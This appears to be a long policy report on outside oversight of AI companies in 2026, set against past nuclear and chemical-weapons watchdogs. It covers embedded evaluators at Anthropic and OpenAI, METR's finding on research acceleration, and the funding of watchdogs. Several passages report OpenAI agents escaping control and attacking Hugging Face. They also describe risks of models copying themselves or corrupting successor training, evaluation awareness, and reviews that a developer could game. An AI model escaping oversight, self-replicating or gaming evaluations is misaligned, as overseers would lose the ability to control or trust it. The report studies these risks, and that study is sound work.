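OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying. It called its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of the models, the foundation of its approach, and said the new framework explains how its practices meet legal requirements. That does not explain the missing ratings, and the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The September accusation is stronger than the February one because anyone can check the documents for the ratings, which leaves little to interpretation.

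The July attack on Hugging Face had also drawn the state's attention to OpenAI. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

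California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A court could still consider the Midas Project's question, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But the state did not need the group's accusations to bring its case.

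The complaint makes an argument similar to the Midas Project's, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had safeguards. But the state has evidence that no outsider had. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even so, the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court, but if they are accurate, even an official who can demand records can struggle to get them.

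### New documents and weaker pledges

The Transparency Index's 2024 edition provides the best evidence that a scorecard changed companies' behaviour. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and every company they had also scored in 2023 disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Many of these disclosures appeared in reports written for the index, so the companies probably would not have made them without it.

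The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, which added companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators harder to meet. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

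Wan and colleagues noticed that the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, a ranking may push the worst performers to publish a little more without giving the leaders any reason to improve.

Safety frameworks have also become longer, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers connect this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. They found that over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index even though it withdrew one of the promises the reviewers cared about most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities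 grow* (2026) reported the companies' retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

Binding promises have worked somewhat better. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to California and Delaware. One required OpenAI's non-profit foundation to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) says this met the agreement's minimum requirements "but not the intent", because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

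In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new Astra model on safety grounds. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and the attorney general was investigating, which would explain the decision even if no scorecard influenced it. The Midas Project had published its second accusation two weeks earlier, but that concerned missing ratings, not this model.

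OpenAI also changed its position on SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert suggested that stricter rules might also slow OpenAI's competitors. The July attack on Hugging Face is again a likelier cause of the change than any watchdog's grade.

The scores and complaints have changed what companies publish, though some of the changes lasted only a year. Nobody has shown that they changed how a company trains, tests or releases a model.

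### The subpoenas of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI put pressure on small critics by sending subpoenas to at least seven non-profits, including the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor and was trying to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home during dinner.

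After Calvin described this publicly in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind several groups that had opposed the restructuring at about the same time. Encode had also filed a brief supporting Musk's position. Kwon said that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Asking about money was reasonable, because a watchdog secretly funded by a competitor would deserve less trust, and Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier.

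The demands went beyond funding. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode had co-sponsored. Johnston said it wanted records of the Midas Project's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring. Both groups denied taking money from Musk. They and other critics called the subpoenas an attempt at intimidation. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that he was uncomfortable with what the company had done.

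OpenAI could have found out who paid its critics without learning whom they talked to. A watchdog with no inside access depends on people willing to talk to it, and a former employee may stop talking if the company can obtain the messages. The burden was also much greater for the Midas Project, which had a tiny staff, than for OpenAI, which already had lawyers working on the case. Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute.

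The subpoenas did not silence the groups that spoke about them. The Midas Project made both of its SB 53 accusations afterwards. No one can count the groups that decided not to criticise OpenAI, or the employees who decided not to call. In November 2026 four non-profits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the safety of their AI development. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

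## Evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices and examine models the public could not use. Agreements set what these *embedded evaluators* may see and publish. The evaluators can study training records and question staff, which people who grade public documents cannot do. But the company grants this access and can withdraw it.

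### Why evaluators wanted to get inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

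According to Apollo, a model could do harm inside a company before release, for example by setting up unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers or corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo cited evaluation awareness as another weakness of tests of a model's final version.

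Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. It was still right about the gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and someone testing only OpenAI's released products would probably have missed the danger.

METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, had greater access when it studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It later investigated the Hugging Face attack. It also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

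METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report with access to some of the company's non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider could have objected to the sample size but would have had trouble finding the miscount. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published an updated review but advised people to read the original.

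### The September pledges

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

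On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic gave them equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require METR to redact some sensitive information. METR could therefore publish a damning conclusion despite Anthropic's objections, but might have to omit the evidence for it.

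Anthropic had also chosen Accenture, a large consulting company, as an evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

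This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard for independence, which says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, might find that harder after a few years of large evaluation budgets. Anthropic responds, correctly, that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet. But companies with billions of dollars to invest could pay into a common fund without waiting for a government to create one.

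### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce published accounts of their terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions of the rest.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
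| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with public results on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

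Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than a watchdog's. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its work on this project is still mainly for the people who train the models.

Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information from what it tells the public, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

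Conversations with staff have stricter rules. If an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo evaluator that the company had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo couldn't publish that on the engineer's word. It would have to establish the fact independently, or OpenAI would have to confirm it in a formal statement, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

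Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. There is a reasonable case for this requirement, because employees can be wrong and a company should have a chance to correct a false rumour. But an employee who believes that managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to raise it on those terms, and may find journalists and campaigners outside the company easier to talk to.

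Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a different restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read models' raw written reasoning, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo had argued for embedding largely because dangers can arise in such models, which nobody outside the company can use.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the conditions of the pilot. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce calls this committee independent, though most of the foundation's directors also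 sit on the company's board.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who has worked at METR and founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

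OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He thought that the agreements might satisfy the White House accord but did not meet Altman's pledge. He is clearly right about the pledge, because the assessors can speak only to approved staff, a restriction that employees rarely face. OpenAI may still extend the access, and Transluce says the two intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

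### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most important inside assessment so far began before either pledge. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic announced employee-like access only two weeks before the assessment ended. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

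Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or little more than half a year of one person's work. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

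METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view, which applied only to well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

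The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

speed-up = yearly gain since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain before October 2025

METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

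When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The comparison also depends on the scale of the index, because doubling the yearly gain means doubling progress only if each point represents about the same improvement.

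METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If the different causes simply add together, this gives a rough idea of how fast Anthropic would be moving without that help:

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the earlier rate

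The same calculation gives 1.06 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 1.4 with a figure of 3. So even if the headline number is badly off, the guess about AI's share implies that, without AI's extra contribution, Anthropic would be progressing only slightly or moderately faster than before. Outsiders are also less able to check that guess than any other part of the assessment.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

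If the evidence includes a method that makes AI research much faster, publishing it could spread the acceleration that worries METR, which is a serious reason to withhold it. But Anthropic would also want to keep such a method from its competitors for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell which concern led to any particular redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

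METR's earlier study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered four companies. By contrast, those companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. The two studies addressed different questions, and how fast a company is improving its models is probably a more valuable secret than how it supervises its agents. If so, companies will tend to redact most heavily when evaluators study how quickly AI is advancing.

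The assessment still affected the public debate. NPR reported that it had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more powerful successors on their own, and that some people in the field were calling for regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its numbers do not establish that timeline, because a company can double its pace with AI's help and still need its human researchers.

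### What Anthropic had said in August

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had told the public in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production systems and that AI had made its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

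METR also saw the private version of the risk report, in which Anthropic expressed less certainty. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

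The public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below that level, when the company wasn't sure. Nobody outside could have learned of that uncertainty from the published report. This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluation can reveal something to the public that black-box testing and scorecards cannot.

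METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up.

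On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. It cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. METR may have influenced the decision or its timing, but a company preparing to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose such things, and Anthropic had been gathering the same data itself. By citing expectations, Anthropic also avoided saying whether METR had been right about the July models.

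### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who normally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing.

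METR's reviews are the best reply to Gyges, who was writing in September, before the November reviews. In May METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it criticised the August report and disclosed the scale of the redactions. An evaluator whose main aim was to please Anthropic would have done none of this. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in both reviews of the company's reports. It was probably right to, since it gave separate reasons in May. Auditors have rules about close social ties because readers can't know whether those ties made a difference in a particular case.

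Gyges makes a stronger case about staffing and authority. Two and a half people can study one question for eleven weeks, but they cannot check everything a large AI company does. After a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

Anthropic could also end METR's access. Doing so after such a public promise would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection, but the Soviet authorities switched off the American seismologists' instruments in 1987 despite the bad publicity. Amodei's comparison with banking is misleading here, because a bank can't send its regulator's supervisors home when it dislikes their findings.

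Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for safety and only make its conduct easier to verify. METR's work in 2026 supports this modest claim. Under this arrangement, Anthropic still decides what to do when an evaluator finds a problem.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is at an early stage. She therefore argues that outside investigators should work as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, gathering evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as possible.

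Cotra writes that readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would let scientists with no stake in an AI company join the discussion. It would also help people tell a good evaluator from a bad one, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as a partial success. METR did not publish its code or the prompts it gave to AI systems, but she thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

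Six weeks later, METR's own assessment of Anthropic fell well short of that standard. Readers of the November assessment have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the conclusion. Cotra had expected some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property, and METR was open about the redactions in this assessment.

Publishing evidence also creates a conflict that METR could not resolve by being more open. Cotra wants evidence published partly because companies learn about one another's work mainly through public documents, and could copy good safety practices. Anthropic removed evidence because other developers might learn from it. Both are right, but about different kinds of information, and a document explaining how AI speeds up research could easily contain both kinds. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, could reduce the problem by reading the unredacted evidence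 and saying whether it agrees with METR's conclusion. The removed evidence would stay private, but METR's would no longer be the only outside opinion.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face has been in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Certification and compulsory audits

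All the agreements of 2026 are voluntary. Two American states have considered giving outside assessors a legal role. An early version of California's 2025 bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification was to be optional, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. Such protection would give companies a strong reason to seek outside checks, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so such a scheme depends on the attorney general's willingness to remove approval from organisations that certify too easily.

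The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. A developer covered by the law will not be able to cancel the audits because it disliked the last one, as Anthropic or OpenAI could do now. But requiring an audit doesn't by itself determine how much evidence the auditor can publish, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

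## What access, funding and credibility explain across the cases

The nine cases differ in who could cut off the evidence, who paid for the work and what changed afterwards.

| Case | Evidence | Who could withhold it | Who paid | Later ground truth | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismologists in Kazakhstan | Ground tremors | Soviet government | Private foundations | Official exchange of test yields, 1988 | House vote in 1986; two stations named in a treaty protocol |
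| Yellow rain | Yellow spots, bees, declassified papers | Governments, for the spots and papers; nobody, for the bees | Mainly the scientists' universities | Bee showers seen in 1984; none for the alleged attacks | Washington kept its accusation |
| VERTIC and the Landmine Monitor | Declarations, tenders, letters | Governments, in part | Governments, foundations and other donors | UN inquiry, for Izium | A Ukrainian criminal case; five countries left the treaty anyway |
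| Natanz and Arak | Satellite images, an exile group's tip | Satellite company, US government | Funders not named | Inspectors' visit, 2003 | US officials spoke openly about the sites |
| China's warheads and silos | Web posts for the warheads, satellite images for the silos | Satellite companies, for the images | Pentagon for the warhead project; foundations for some silo work | None for the warhead total; US commanders agreed about the silos | Hearings in Congress; support for weapons plans already under way |
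| Chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria | Soil, videos, rocket remains | Iraq until 1991, for the soil | Rights groups' own budgets | Undeclared munitions found in 2026 | French arrest warrants |
| Tests of public AI models | Models on sale | AI companies | Donors, with free use of models | Companies' internal data, in part | No particular decision known |
| Data centres and safety promises | Satellite images, permits, company documents | Satellite and AI companies | Mostly donors | A few permits and company statements | Some companies published more |
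| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, interviews | AI companies | Donors; Anthropic, for Accenture | None yet | Unclear |

### Independent access or deep access

Control over the evidence did not decide how much a watchdog achieved, because the groups that nobody could cut off did not achieve the most. The seismologists needed Soviet permission to work in Kazakhstan and lost it for several days in 1987, yet the two stations in the treaty protocol are as concrete a result as any in the table. The scientists who watched bees in Thailand needed nobody's permission, but the US government never changed its position.

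Independent access had a different benefit. It made findings hard to dismiss because doubters could watch the bees themselves, or buy pictures of Yumen and count the domes. The redactions prevent them from checking METR's assessment of Anthropic in the same way.

Satellite images did not protect watchdogs from error. The Georgetown project had them and still promoted a warhead figure that was far too high, and an accurate picture of Tuwaitha supported a false suspicion.

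Deep access let watchdogs answer questions about purpose and conduct that nobody could settle from outside. The visitors to the Krasnoyarsk radar could measure its receivers, and METR could read how unsure Anthropic was about the pace of its own research.

Some of what looks like an effect of deep access may come from whatever made the watched party willing to grant it, and a comparison of nine cases cannot separate the two. The watched party decides when to let outsiders in, and it usually has a reason. Gorbachev, for example, had a use for foreign witnesses. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, attribute the embedding pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to mounting public and political pressure.

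### Why people believed them

Credentials mostly helped a group get a hearing, which is why Cochran recruited a specialist in detecting nuclear tests. But credentials were a poor guide to who was right. Phillip Karber of the Georgetown project was a former senior Pentagon official, and the Minnesota laboratory had experience with the toxins it reported in yellow rain, whereas the man who identified the Ghouta rocket was an amateur blogger.

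Whether a group published its methods did more to determine which of its claims lasted. Karber's slides cited their sources, so Gregory Kulacki could trace the warhead figure to a magazine article in a Hong Kong library. METR published enough for outsiders to find faults in its time horizons. Publishing a method does not make the result correct. Katz and Singer disclosed every score in their yellow rain study, but that mainly made its faults easier to find. A group can also keep an audience without publishing its methods, since companies pay SemiAnalysis for a data centre model it does not publish.

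Later confirmation is the best evidence that a group was right, but it usually comes after decisions have been made. Inspectors reached Natanz about ten weeks after CNN broadcast pictures of the site. Confirmation of the Ghouta rocket findings took almost thirteen years. Confirmation can also make a group's next claim more credible, which is risky because that claim may be wrong. The exile group that was right about Natanz was later wrong about the Tehran basement.

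### Whether success needed a powerful ally

The outsiders who influenced a state's actions nearly always had help from someone with formal power. Velikhov in Moscow and a majority in the House helped the seismologists, and French judges helped the groups that documented the Ghouta attack. The yellow rain scientists had no comparable ally in Washington, and they changed expert opinion but not policy.

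A watchdog that suspects cheating usually needs someone else with the right to go in and look, and official inspections suggest why such an ally matters. In *Who Watches?*, a short study from a research sprint, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms agreements by who does the inspecting. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. Institutions such as treaty bodies run only 21 percent of mechanisms overall, but they run 9 of the 13 that provide for challenge inspections, which test a suspicion of cheating. Based on their overall share, they would be expected to run about three. The study takes this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when states distrust each other. But 13 is a small number, and the pattern may arise because treaties with many members tend both to create institutions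 and to allow challenge inspections.

Two of the AI cases suggest that watchdogs can get results without an ally. The Transparency Index led companies to disclose new information without a legislature's backing, and critics probably got Google to publish its model card sooner. Neither result required much of the companies. Having an ally also didn't guarantee success. Negotiators dropped the House's testing measure within months, and the British parliamentarians who accused Google DeepMind got little more than a denial.

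This explanation fits best of the three, but it is partly circular. Powerful bodies choose the findings that suit them, as the Pentagon did with the Chinese silos and the State Department with Natanz. A finding that supports a department's position will look influential even if the department would have done the same without it.

### The failures nobody wrote up

These cases are also a biased sample, because people write histories of watchdogs that found something, and participants write many of those histories. A group that searches satellite images for a year without finding anything may not publish at all.

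Selective recording can make outside investigations look far more successful than they are. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 investigations and five change a decision. If historians describe all five successes but only five of the 95 failures, half of the recorded cases will be successes, although the true success rate is 5 percent. The Georgetown project and Tuwaitha are on record mainly because they were spectacular mistakes, and ordinary failures are probably much more common.

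A funder's review of everything it paid for is less prone to this bias because it includes work that nobody remembers. The MacArthur Foundation commissioned such a review of its nuclear grants and left the field because of the results.

### Who paid for nuclear monitoring

The MacArthur Foundation has made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants since 1984, worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Its last large nuclear programme, Nuclear Challenges, gave $130.2 million to 94 organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The programme's goals included a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* records that reviewers credited grantees with helping to keep channels open between governments but saw no "line-of-sight" from the grants to the goals. In February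 2021 the foundation told grantees that the programme would end.

That is some of the best evidence available on average watchdogs rather than famous ones, and it is discouraging. It is also a harsh test, because a grantee could do excellent work on Chinese missiles and contribute nothing to that agreement. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that people had been working on weapons-usable material since the 1960s, and that expecting a breakthrough in five or ten years could be unrealistic.

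The decision mattered so much because there were few other funders. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding for all nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. The US government was spending $63.4 billion a year on nuclear weapons, or about $1,350 for every private dollar. Another large funder, the Hewlett Foundation, had already made its last nuclear grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Many of the remaining grants are small. For example, Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $35,000 for the Nuclear Information Project, the team at the Federation of American Scientists that counts the world's warheads.

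Toma expected a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, to give about $10 million a year, leaving a gap of about $5 million after 2023. She was very confident that MacArthur's departure would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She had worked for a network of peace and security funders and was urging others to give, so she had reason to stress the danger.

The early effects were milder. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) examined the final round of roughly $30 million in grants, drawing on interviews with 68 people. Nearly half of the ten "anchor" organisations, which received flexible support, had found at least some replacement money. Most worried about whether they could continue as before. A couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple were confident. A few grantees said that women and people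 of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show how many analysts would eventually leave.

Foundation money had made these groups independent of governments, but it left them vulnerable when philanthropists' priorities changed. The Federation of American Scientists, whose analysts found the silo field near Hami, was among the last recipients of the MacArthur Foundation's Nuclear Challenges grants. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* lists its grant under cultivating diversity and inclusion, not monitoring. That purpose may well be good, but a group that has to follow its funders' priorities has less time for its own.

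### Who pays for METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research

AI watchdogs have more money, and some of it comes from people close to the industry. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from donors brought together through TED, the conference organisation. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Longview, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

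METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that those employees direct. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, wrote in an earlier online post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was then open to employees' gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that this was a conflicting incentive.

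METR still accepts free computing from AI companies, which is a conflict of interest. It uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and gives no figure for their value. Satellite companies once donated pictures to Hans Kristensen too, but he used them to study China, not the companies. If an AI company stopped the tokens after a critical report, METR could buy access like any other customer, but it would need more money from its donors. It also has to offer salaries that can attract people who, Barnes says, might otherwise work at those companies.

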